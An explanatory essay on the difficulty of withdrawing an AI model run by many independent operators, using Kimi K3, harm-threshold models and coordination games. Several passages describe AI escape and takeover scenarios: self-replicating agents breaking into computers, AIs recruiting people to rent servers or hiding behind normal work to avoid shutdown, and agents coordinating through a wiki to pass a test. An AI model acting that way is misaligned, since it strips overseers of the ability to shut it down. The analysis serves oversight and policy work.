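# Withdrawing one AI model from many independent operators

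## Who runs one model, and what each party can switch off

Withdrawing an AI model means ending people's ability to run or use it. A developer might want to withdraw a model that turns out to help criminals or that behaves in ways nobody can correct, and a government might order a withdrawal against the developer's wishes. Popular models rarely run in one building under one company, which makes withdrawal harder. The company that trained a model may serve it from its own data centres while cloud companies serve other copies, other businesses resell access, and firms or hobbyists run copies on their own machines. An operator is any party that runs a model or sells access to it. A withdrawal is full if no operator still runs the model, and partial otherwise.

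Every operator can stop its own copies of the model, but often no operator can stop all of them, because a model is a set of files that can be copied and run on separate machines.

### What a copy is and how an operator serves it

A language model is a collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials that training adjusts until the system predicts text well. After training, the numbers are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files, the accompanying code and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

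To serve a copy, an operator first puts the model's files on its machines. An inference server, such as vLLM or SGLang, then loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and opens a network address. An application sends text to that address, and the server runs the text through the weights and returns a reply in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gives two commands for this on its download page, one to install vLLM and one to start it.

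Stopping that program ends the service within seconds, but the files stay on the disk. The operator can usually bring the model back with the command that first started it, unless it also deletes the files and every backup.

Who holds the files depends on how the developer released the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can reach to one whose weights, code and training data anyone may take. For withdrawal, the important point is in the middle of that scale, where the files leave the developer's control. The weights of a hosted model, such as GPT or Claude, remain with the developer and the cloud companies it has contracts with, and everyone else reaches the model over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

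### Kimi K3, before and after 27 July 2026

Moonshot's model Kimi K3 was on both sides of that line within a fortnight. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own apps and programming interface (API). In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Demand overwhelmed the company's computers almost at once, and, as Scientific American reported, it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days.

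For those eleven days K3 was a hosted model, and Moonshot could probably have withdrawn it alone by stopping its own servers. This is uncertain because the company was already working with outside hosts on technical details, and some of them may have had the files early.

*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported the release on 27 July, the date Moonshot had set. The programmer Simon Willison looked over the files and the licence the same day. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), he noted that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers already offered the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. The size is consistent with the four bits per weight listed in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and the format's scaling factors, plus any parts stored at higher precision,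 would account for the rest.

A file of that size fits on one ordinary two-terabyte disk. Running K3 costs far more than storing it, because Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerator chips.

### The layers of operators

Six kinds of party can hold or sell a model like this. The table shows what each can do about a withdrawal.

| Party | What it can switch off | Whom it can notify | What it cannot see |
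|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Its own servers and its customers' accounts | Account holders, and the hosts it has contracts with | Use of copies that others run, unless they report it |
| Contracted cloud | The model on its own platform | Its customers and the developer | Copies on other clouds |
| Reseller or gateway | Its listing and its customers' access, but no copy of the model | Its customers and the hosts behind it | People who buy from those hosts directly |
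| Commercial host of open weights | Its own servers and stored files | Its customers, and the developer if they have a contract | Other hosts, and copies its customers download elsewhere |
| Private self-hoster | Its own copy | Its own staff or users | Warnings that go only to registered customers |
| Holder of a leaked copy | Its own copy | Anyone it shared the copy with | Private notices between the developer and lawful operators |

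**The developer and its contracted clouds.** A developer that runs its own service can stop the servers, close an account or write to every customer. It has less control over copies that a cloud company runs on its own machines. Whether the developer can stop those copies itself or has to ask the cloud company depends on their contract and how they built the service. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 across several clouds in June 2026.

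The developer also has to negotiate what it can see of its model's use on a cloud. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, which drew on Reuters, the parties had not settled what data Moonshot would get or how anyone would audit the number of tokens. The cloud would both count the tokens and pay the share. The article treats this as a billing problem, but it also affects withdrawal. A developer that cannot check a cloud's token counts cannot confirm that the count has fallen to zero, so it would have to take the cloud's word that the model had stopped.

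**Resellers and gateways.** A reseller sells access to a model it does not control. OpenRouter is a gateway, a kind of reseller that passes each customer's request to one of many hosts. It could end all access to K3 through its service at once by dropping the model from its list, but every copy would keep running for anyone who bought directly from a host.

OpenRouter's everyday service makes a withdrawal by any single host less effective. A later version of its listing, *MoonshotAI*, shows 19 providers for K3, up from the seven Willison counted. When one of them returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to another if the customer's settings allow it. The busiest entry on the page carried 14.4% of the K3 tokens that passed through OpenRouter. If that host had switched the model off, more than 85% of the traffic would have been unaffected, and most of the rest could have moved to other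 hosts automatically. One entry had an uptime of only 77%, and rerouting can hide such gaps from customers. Software that bypasses OpenRouter can switch hosts nearly as easily, because the server commands on Moonshot's download page produce an address that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as OpenRouter's own address does. OpenRouter tells developers that changing the address is enough for most programs.

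The gateway does have something a withdrawal would need, namely a list of hosts by name. It covers only those that sell through OpenRouter.

**Commercial hosts of open weights** download the files and sell access to the model from their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Scientific American that publishing the weights gives access to computing capacity that other firms have already paid for. That is a good reason for a company short of chips to publish them. But each new host can then switch off the model on its own machines, and Moonshot cannot.

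Moonshot can still set terms for operators through its licence. The licence for its previous model, K2, was a standard permissive text with an added requirement that very large products display the model's name. K3's licence goes further. Companies that offer "Model as a Service" must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than 20 million US dollars over any twelve months. The licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. According to the blog Interconnected, the threshold is comically low, and almost every cloud platform that resells models is probably above it. If companies comply, Moonshot will have a contract with nearly every large host, and so a contact at each. It has already signed with some smaller cloud platforms, according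 to a news report that Euronext carried, though the report's sources gave no details.

Those private agreements could include a duty to stop on request. The public licence grants the right to use, copy, modify and sell the model with no end date, and it has no clause that lets Moonshot end the permission or tell users to stop. It requires users to obey applicable law, so running K3 in defiance of a legal ban would also breach the licence. That would give Moonshot grounds for complaint but no means of switching the model off.

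The exemptions are broad. Small hosts need no agreement. Businesses that only relay requests to someone else's copy fall outside the definition, and much of what gateways do is relaying of this kind. Internal use is exempt at any scale, so a bank could run K3 for all its employees without Moonshot knowing. Only the old display rule makes use more visible, and it still applies to commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue.

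A contract also gives a developer less control over an open-weight model than over a hosted one. A cloud cannot run a hosted model without signing with its developer, but a host that breaks its agreement with Moonshot still has 1.56 terabytes of working files, and Moonshot's remedy is to go to court.

Customers of these hosts are even further removed from Moonshot. NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service under its own terms. It disclaims ownership of the model and makes a minor error in labelling the licence "Modified MIT", a name Willison points out Moonshot no longer uses for K3. A person who tries the model there deals with NVIDIA, and Moonshot has no direct way to reach them.

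**Private self-hosters.** Interconnected notes that anyone with the hardware can run K3 without contacting its maker. It is hard to know how many do. Analysts in the report on Euronext's site expect few customers to take on the cost, and The Next Web estimated that only a handful of companies can serve the model. That estimate looks too low given the 19 hosts on OpenRouter, and Dell's model hub already pairs K3 with a Dell server for firms that want a private installation. The number of private self-hosters could be much larger for smaller open-weight models, which need far less hardware.

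A developer normally cannot count these copies. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data by themselves, but code that comes with them could. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users of open-weight models might not know whether the systems "phone home" with their data. An operator can read the code, replace it or keep the machine offline. A developer that wanted to warn private users of a dangerous flaw would mostly have to announce it in public, where attackers could read it too.

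**Holders of leaked copies.** If a hosted model's weights are stolen or leaked, the host can no longer switch off every copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a thief who means to use a model has every reason to keep quiet, and the company that lost it may too. Whoever holds such a copy has no contract with the host and appears on no customer list, so withdrawing the copy poses the same problem as withdrawing an open-weight model whose operators are unknown.

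### Why nobody can roll back published weights

Bengio and colleagues write that once a model's weights are available for download, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

A downloaded model is a complete copy that works without any further contact with the original, and the developer cannot change its files remotely. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models, can take down the original page, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Someone more determined can use a copy saved earlier or look for a mirror, a copy of the weights posted under another account, in another format or on another site. The developer has little time to change its mind before others download the weights. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), the countdown page for K3, showed 230 people waiting with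 almost two days to go and offered an email alert as soon as the weights went public.

Updating an open-weight model to remove a dangerous ability is a milder remedy than withdrawing it, but no easier to enforce. If a model is hosted, its hosts can fix a flaw for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

Nobody can recall the files, but a model affects the world only while it runs. A model of K3's size runs only where someone has assembled and powered a large number of expensive chips. K3's weights could survive on thousands of disks while hardly anybody was able to use them. This would be a kind of withdrawal, and it would depend on the hardware's owners.

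It is hard to dispute that every machine has an owner who can cut the power, and people who expect AI systems to stay under human control often appeal to this. It is less clear whether people can switch off a model just because each operator can switch off its own copy. The operators are separate companies and individuals in different countries, and only some have a contract to lose. If some operators stop running the model, their customers can move to those who continue.

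## How complete a withdrawal has to be

Before asking anyone to switch off a model, a developer or government has to decide how much of its use can safely continue. Stopping 95% of that use might prevent nearly all the harm or hardly any, depending on how the harm varies with the use that remains.

Residual capacity, written r in the formulas below, is the share of a model's computing capacity that still runs it after a withdrawal. It is 1 if no operator has stopped and 0 after a full withdrawal. H is the harm the model would do if every operator kept running it.

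### Three ways harm can vary with residual capacity

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which are things like flood protection that benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that other rules are possible. Under its weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody. In a withdrawal, each operator contributes by shutting down its own copies, and which rule applies depends on the danger the model poses.

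In the simplest case, harm is proportional to residual capacity:

harm = H × r

Each host that stops running the model removes its share of the harm, as under the summation rule. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong drug dose to one in every 100,000 people who ask. Halving the number of people who can ask halves the number of wrong doses.

Proportionality is a less safe assumption for fraud, which Bengio and colleagues count with scams and blackmail among the well-documented misuses of AI. Scammers look for a model that works and may need only a little of its capacity. If fraud made up 1% of a model's use and 5% of the capacity survived, the surviving hosts could handle all of the fraud and still have capacity for other customers. Harm would fall in proportion only if scammers lost access at the same rate as everyone else, or if the remaining capacity became too expensive for them.

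In the threshold case, the model does harm only if enough of it is running:

harm = 0 if r is below r\*, and H otherwise

Vaccination can eliminate a disease from a country without reaching everyone. The disease dies out once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune (Barrett, *Global Disease Eradication*). Polio has an R0 of about 6, so five people in six have to be immune. For measles, R0 can be more than twice as large, which puts the threshold above 92%.

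One such danger is a population of misbehaving AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of it. In each time step, a fraction μ of the agents drops out because their computing budgets run out, their credentials expire, or somebody finds them and shuts them down. The others work together on one break-in, which succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it adds κ new agents for every existing one. The population grows if κ × p is greater than μ, so the break-even probability is μ/κ.

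More agents can search for more ways in, so p rises with the number of agents. That produces a critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Here p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref agents, p_crit is the break-even rate, and β measures how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. A group of 16 agents would shrink, but any group larger than about 463 agents would grow.

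Suppose 10,000 such agents were running. A withdrawal that stopped 95% of them would leave 500, enough for the population to recover, while one that stopped 96% would leave 400, which would die out. If defenders cut off agents a quarter faster, the break-even rate would rise from 20% to 25% and the critical population from 463 to about 2,900, so stopping 71% of the agents would be enough.

These numbers are only illustrative. Crawley and Tanaka do not establish that any real population is near such a threshold, and they note that OpenAI's published results for agent teams on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. Whoever sets the target for a withdrawal would be guessing at r\*. Research on climate tipping points suggests that this could go badly. The experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, together with earlier ones, suggest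 that groups may need to know a threshold to within 10% to 30% of its value before they act together to avoid it. Even groups that received an early warning did not act cautiously.

In the last case, harm follows if any copy survives:

harm = 0 if r = 0, and H otherwise

Withdrawing a model from many operators is a weakest-link problem. If each operator scores 1 for stopping and 0 for not stopping, the protection everyone gets is the lowest score. One hold-out, meaning an operator that keeps running the model after a request or order to stop, therefore reduces that protection to zero. Barrett treats disease eradication the same way. Each country has its own vaccination threshold, and the disease is eradicated only when the country with the lowest coverage reaches its threshold.

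Help with biological weapons is the usual example of an AI risk that calls for complete withdrawal, because a novice needs only one working copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

The formula is a little too strict, since a surviving copy does this kind of harm only if someone who wants it finds it. Suppose each remaining operator has a 1% chance per year of serving such a person, independently of the others. With 1,000 operators, at least one almost certainly will. The chance is still 99.3% with 495 operators, but falls to 9.6% with 10. Stopping the first half of the operators therefore barely reduces the risk, and most of the benefit comes from stopping the last few hundred.

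A danger can also move from one case to another as models improve. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population of any size tends to grow if a single agent working alone succeeds more often than the break-even rate. One surviving agent could then be enough to regrow the population.

Even a full withdrawal may not last. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) quotes the definition that health officials used for smallpox, which requires a permanent reduction to zero, after which nobody has to take further measures. Barrett adds that a disease can be eradicated only if it has no reservoir outside humans. Saved weights are a similar reservoir, so even after every operator had stopped running an open-weight model, someone would have to keep checking that nobody had started it again.

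### The chance that everyone complies

If n operators each comply independently with probability p, the chance that all of them comply is pⁿ. With 1,000 operators and a 99% probability of compliance, which is better than most product recalls achieve, that chance is about 0.004%, and an average of ten operators would not comply. For a 95% chance of full compliance, each operator would need a 99.995% probability of complying.

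The table also gives the chance of full compliance for smaller groups. The first row uses 19 operators, the number of providers that OpenRouter listed for Kimi K3.

| Number of operators | Each complies with probability 0.9 | Each complies with probability 0.99 | Each complies with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

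These results depend heavily on the operators deciding independently. Suppose the 1,000 operators all rent their machines from five clouds, 200 on each, and a cloud that complies cuts off all of its tenants. If each cloud independently complies with probability 0.99, the chance of a full withdrawal is 95%. The average number of hold-outs is still ten, but usually there are none, and occasionally an entire cloud refuses and its 200 operators keep running the model. Anyone who needs a full withdrawal therefore has a better chance with a few large intermediaries than with a thousand separate operators, even if each intermediary is no more likely to comply than each operator.

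Operators also differ greatly in size. Suppose ten hosts carry 90% of a model's capacity and the other 990 operators share the remaining 10% equally. If the ten hosts and half of the others comply, 95% of the capacity is gone, but 495 operators still run the model. The completion rate, the share of those affected that have carried out the remedy by a given date, would be 50.5% measured by operators and 95% measured by capacity. A government that announced either number alone would mislead people about some dangers. The 95% figure is the better guide to the danger of wrong drug doses but is nearly irrelevant to the danger of help with weapons.

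### When a partial withdrawal is worth ordering

A partial withdrawal is worth ordering if

P × H × a > C

P is the probability that the danger is real, H is the size of the harm, a is the share of the harm the withdrawal would prevent, and C is the total loss the withdrawal causes, including to people who were using the model for good purposes.

A 2% chance of 10 billion dollars of harm is an expected loss of 200 million dollars. The value of the withdrawal that removes 95% of capacity but leaves 495 operators depends on how the harm arises. If harm is proportional to capacity, a is 0.95 and the withdrawal is worth 190 million. If there is a threshold, the withdrawal is worth either the full 200 million or nothing, so a planner who is 60% confident that removing 95% is enough should value it at 120 million. If any copy can do the harm, and each surviving operator has the 1% chance of serving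 the wrong person, the probability of harm hardly changes and the withdrawal is worth about 1.4 million. If the withdrawal cost 100 million dollars, it would be sensible in the first two cases and a waste of money in the third.

A partial withdrawal might still make sense as the first stage of a full one, but the planner should then judge the whole effort by its chance of leaving no operator with the model. If a full withdrawal would bring an expected benefit of 200 million dollars by succeeding, a 0.004% chance of success makes it worth less than 9,000 dollars. Unless the planner can raise those odds, the money would do more good on defences that work no matter who has the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

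The rule also gives a stopping point. In the proportional case, the 495 remaining operators account for 5% of the expected harm, or 10 million dollars. Pursuing each one is therefore worth about 20,000 dollars, and tracking down a small operator in another country could easily cost more. Disease campaigns face similar rising costs. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) studied the campaign against guinea worm when only 25 cases had been reported in a year and the cost per case was higher than ever before. Paying that much can be right if the aim is eradication, because most of the benefit comes from eliminating the last cases. But raising the money is hard. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) put the benefits of eradicating smallpox at more than 400 times the costs, and the campaign still had trouble finding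 funds.

A partial withdrawal can do more harm than good. The first operators to obey an order are likely to be law-abiding companies, and some of them may be using the model to find and fix security holes. If they stop using it and criminals do not, attackers keep a tool that defenders have lost. It therefore matters which operators will comply, as well as how many.

### The argument from revocable access

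In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the writer Holden Karnofsky takes up a common reply to fears of an AI takeover, which is that AIs are only software and people could unplug the servers. Written out in full, the reply goes something like this:

1. A model can act only while it runs, and to run it needs computers, electricity, accounts and money.
2. Every one of these things belongs to some person or organisation that can take it back.
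3. So people can take all of them back.
4. If the model became dangerous, people would do so in time.
5. So a model that has only revocable access cannot do lasting harm against people's will.

Arguments like the step from 2 to 3 often fail. For example, any one customer of a bank can withdraw her savings, but the customers cannot all do so at once, because the bank has lent out most of the money.

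Unlike a withdrawal in a bank run, one operator's shutdown doesn't use up anything that another operator needs. If all 1,000 operators switched off the model at noon, every copy would stop at noon. So step 3 is true in the sense that nothing physical prevents it, just as nothing physical prevents all the drivers in a country from obeying the speed limit tomorrow.

Step 4 also needs somebody who can get all the operators to act, or at least a good chance that they will. In the example with 1,000 operators, step 2 holds for each operator 99% of the time, but the joint shutdown happens only 0.004% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the profit an operator may make by staying on when its competitors leave.

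The argument can survive this objection for some kinds of danger. If harm is proportional to the capacity still running, the argument doesn't need step 3, because it is enough that people can take most of that capacity back. If harm occurs only above a threshold, the argument still works provided that the operators who comply hold enough of the capacity to bring the rest below it. But if a single copy can do the damage, the conclusion does not follow from each copy having an owner who can switch it off.

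Other critics attack different steps. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people to rent servers for them, or could hide what they are doing behind work that looks normal. In both cases a human could still switch the AIs off, but the recruits don't want to and the deceived company sees no reason to, so step 4 fails even though step 2 is true. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagines a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Step 2 would then be false, regardless of legal ownership.

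Christiano's scenario is very different from a model on 19 hosts, but it shows that the argument depends on timing. Access that people can revoke this year may be much harder to revoke after they have built their companies and armies around it.

### Do copies fail together?

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 1% chance of turning against its users. If the chances are independent, about ten copies will go wrong, people will probably notice some of them, and the rest will keep working. If the copies always behave alike, there is a 99% chance that none go wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do at once, perhaps with no earlier incident as a warning. The average number of bad copies is ten in both cases. But a harm that requires at least 500 bad copies would almost never happen in the first case and would have a 1% chance of happening in the second.

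Much of the worry about AI takeover depends on something like the second world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for concern into six claims. The fourth is that some badly designed systems will seek power over people, and the fifth is that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. A few rogue copies among many well-behaved ones would make the fourth claim true but fall far short of the fifth. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how the problem might grow that large through what he calls a correlated automation failure. A war or cyberattack pushes some automated systems into situations unlike their training, their failures create stranger situations for other systems, and the failures spread until people cannot recover.

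There is good evidence that different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

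Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer will attract almost any model. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, then measured the remaining agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. These scores are lower than Kim and colleagues' percentages partly because they also count questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Different models do seem to share weaknesses, to a moderate degree.

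Copies of one model should be closer to the Llama pair's 97%, since they have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, their tools, what they have seen so far and the randomness in their word choice. But none of these studies measured whether models would turn on people at the same moment, which is very different from choosing the same wrong answer in an exam.

Copies of a model can fail in the same way without acting together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models families of AI instances in which each instance either serves people or pursues its own ends. A family can hedge by including both types if its instances choose separately, but not if they must all choose alike. A mixed family would be much easier to withdraw, because some copies would cooperate with the shutdown or report the others.

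The evidence on which assumption is right is mixed. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environments, and they used it to help one another pass a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that simple copying explains most of the pattern. The agents wrote where others had written and worded their messages as others had. So copies can work together without a plan, as long as they can read each other's messages. This also gives operators an option short of a shutdown, since blocking the wiki would have separated the agents while leaving them all running.

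Identical weights make it easier for copies to act together, but they don't guarantee it, and in other experiments coordination was more fragile. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) found that whether agents synchronized depended on how the researchers described the group's situation to them, and that a description could have opposite effects on GPT and Claude. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that coordination is hard to judge from the outside, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

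The stronger reply to the worry is that most of the hardware would be in a few places. Karnofsky estimates that a company could use the computers that trained the first human-level AI to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a smaller figure of millions of instances on a training cluster. On either estimate, millions of copies would start out on one company's machines. Karnofsky concedes that people could drastically reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few sites that hold most of the servers. But he argues that the AIs would see this coming and try to get a safe site of their own first, and that even a modest site could house a very large population. If he is right, the concentration of hardware gives people an advantage only while they can still find most of it.

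Every copy also needs continued access to power, chips and accounts. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents drop out steadily as budgets run down and credentials expire, without any coordination. If a cloud provider grants access for a month at a time, the access ends unless it is renewed, so the provider doesn't have to notice a problem and act, as it would if access were indefinite. Short grants would raise the rate of loss, though they would not stop agents that steal new credentials faster than the old ones lapse. In the worked example, raising the rate of loss by a quarter made the critical population six times larger.

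Someone still has to decide which grants to renew, and companies may well give that job to AI. Christiano expects that people will have to automate much of the monitoring that catches misbehaving systems. But a monitor with the same weaknesses as the model it watches could miss that model's failures. Using several different models as monitors may help less than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were sometimes outvoted.

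## Why operators may not withdraw when all would gain from it

Suppose 100 operators run a model that they all think is dangerous, and each would be better off if they all switched it off. They may still keep running it. Two simple games with made-up payoffs illustrate two reasons why, and a remedy that works in one game can fail in the other.

### Staying pays whatever the others do

In the first game, an operator that withdraws loses 10, say in profit from its customers. Its withdrawal also reduces the risk to everyone, which is worth 1 to each of the 100 operators, including itself. An operator that withdraws alone gains 1 and loses 10, so it ends up with −9. If all 100 withdraw, each gains 100 and loses 10, so each ends up with +90.

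Each operator gets 90 if all withdraw and 0 if none do, but each does better by staying. If the other 99 withdraw, an operator gets 99 by staying and 90 by withdrawing. If nobody else withdraws, it gets 0 by staying and −9 by withdrawing. Staying is better by 9 in both cases, so self-interested operators all stay. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, and it fits dangers where the harm is proportional to the capacity still running.

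The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail in this way, while small groups do better because each member keeps a larger share of the benefit it produces. In this game, the total benefit of a withdrawal is ten times what the operator loses by withdrawing, so any operator that bore more than a tenth of the total risk would withdraw without waiting for the others. If five equal cloud providers ran the model and bore all the risk between them, each would keep a fifth of the benefit of its own withdrawal, so all five would withdraw.

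For large groups, Olson proposed a reward or penalty that applies to each member separately. Here, a penalty of more than 9 for staying would be enough. Reassuring operators about each other would not help, because an operator certain that the other 99 would withdraw would still gain 9 by staying.

### Nobody wants to stop for nothing

In the second game, an operator still loses 10 by withdrawing, but each operator gains 100 if all of them withdraw and nothing if any of them stays. This is the weakest-link case, where one surviving copy can do all the damage. An operator that expects all the others to withdraw now wants to withdraw too, since it gets 90 by withdrawing and 0 by staying. If it expects even one other operator to stay, it would lose 10 by withdrawing and gain nothing.

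Let q be the chance that the other 99 all withdraw. The average gain from withdrawing is 100q − 10, which is positive if q is above 10%. If the operators decide independently, each of the 99 has to be about 97.7% likely to withdraw for q to reach 10%. If each is 95% likely to withdraw, the chance that all of them do is only 0.6%.

Operators can fail to withdraw the model even though none of them gains by keeping it. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found the same pattern among firms whose safety depends on one another. When the firms are identical, either all of them or none invest in protection across a wide range of costs and risks.

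Their main example is airlines that screen baggage. Suppose a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. The risks here are unrealistically high, with a 20% chance of a bomb in the airline's own unscreened bags and a 10% chance of one in unscreened bags that another airline passes on. If the other airline screens, screening its own bags is worth 200. If the other doesn't, there is a 10% chance of losing the plane anyway, so screening is worth only 180. An airline that can screen for 190 will do so only if it expects the other to. AI operators could be in a similar position if a disaster caused by one host's copy would turn the public against all of them.

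The solution is to change what operators expect of each other. Suppose there are 100 operators, and each thinks every other one is 95% likely to withdraw. At first none withdraws. But once 55 have visibly withdrawn, each of the rest depends on only 44 others. The chance that all 44 comply is just over 10%, which is enough for the rest to follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can lead all the others to follow the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest such group. A few large cloud providers could form one if most of the other operators rented machines from them.

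A penalty above 10 would also solve the second game, but someone would need the power to impose it on all 100 operators. Visible commitment doesn't need that power, but operators must be able to see each other stop. It is easy to see that a public host has stopped, because its address no longer responds, but hard to see whether a bank has stopped running the model internally.

### Customers who move, and harm to outsiders

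In both games, a hold-out gains nothing from the others' departure. In practice, some customers would move to it, and a gateway like OpenRouter may send them there automatically. If 99 operators withdraw, they give up business worth 990. A lone hold-out that picked up more than 90 of that, about 9%, would do better by staying than by withdrawing too. An operator in the second game would then have a reason to stay even if it fully trusted the others to withdraw.

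The first game also gets worse if the hold-out takes half the business. Staying would then be worth 594 and withdrawing 90, so the penalty for staying would have to exceed 504 instead of 9. The supply of chips limits how many customers a hold-out can serve, but it could respond to a shortage by raising its prices.

Customers who move also reduce the benefit of everyone else's withdrawal. Commey (2026) likewise argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model from release delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and favours attackers if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

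Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model don't run models. If operators bore only a twentieth of the harm, each would gain 5 and lose 10 from a joint withdrawal in either game. They would have no coordination problem, because they would be better off keeping the model running while others bore most of the harm. Trust between operators would not help the public. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models how computer users protect themselves, and lets them spend on self-insurance, which covers only their own losses, instead of on protection that everyone shares. An operator with good insurance has even less reason to remove the danger.

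### When operators honestly disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that every operator agrees the model is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, even operators who care only about the public good may fail to withdraw it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations where any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, whoever is most optimistic about the action decides for the whole group. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

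Applied to withdrawal, their model works as follows. Each operator estimates the value of keeping the model available, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value is −1, so that everyone would be better off without the model. If p is the chance that one operator wrongly thinks the value is positive, the chance that at least one of N operators does so is

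1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p, the chance that any one operator makes a mistake, is about 16%. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one operator makes a mistake is about 50% with four operators and 96% with 19, the number serving Kimi K3 on OpenRouter. But operators who read the same test report would make some of the same mistakes, and if they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 16%.

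Bostrom and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where any one person can spoil an initiative. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. A full withdrawal can likewise fail if one operator refuses.

One of their remedies is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In an example where the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four people is to act only if their own estimate is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above 0. An operator that knew several others were hesitating over the same model would therefore need strong evidence of its benefits before keeping it running.

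In the example with 19 operators, a majority vote would cut the chance of wrongly keeping the model from 96% to about 0.02%. But the choice of voters could bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take part in an initiative because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among a model's hosts would leave out companies that considered it too dangerous to host. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that someone who plans to go ahead regardless of the result should have a vote.

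Scientists have managed a joint pause of this kind. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the risks, and they kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following February. They had an advantage over AI hosts, because they weren't selling the same service to the same customers.

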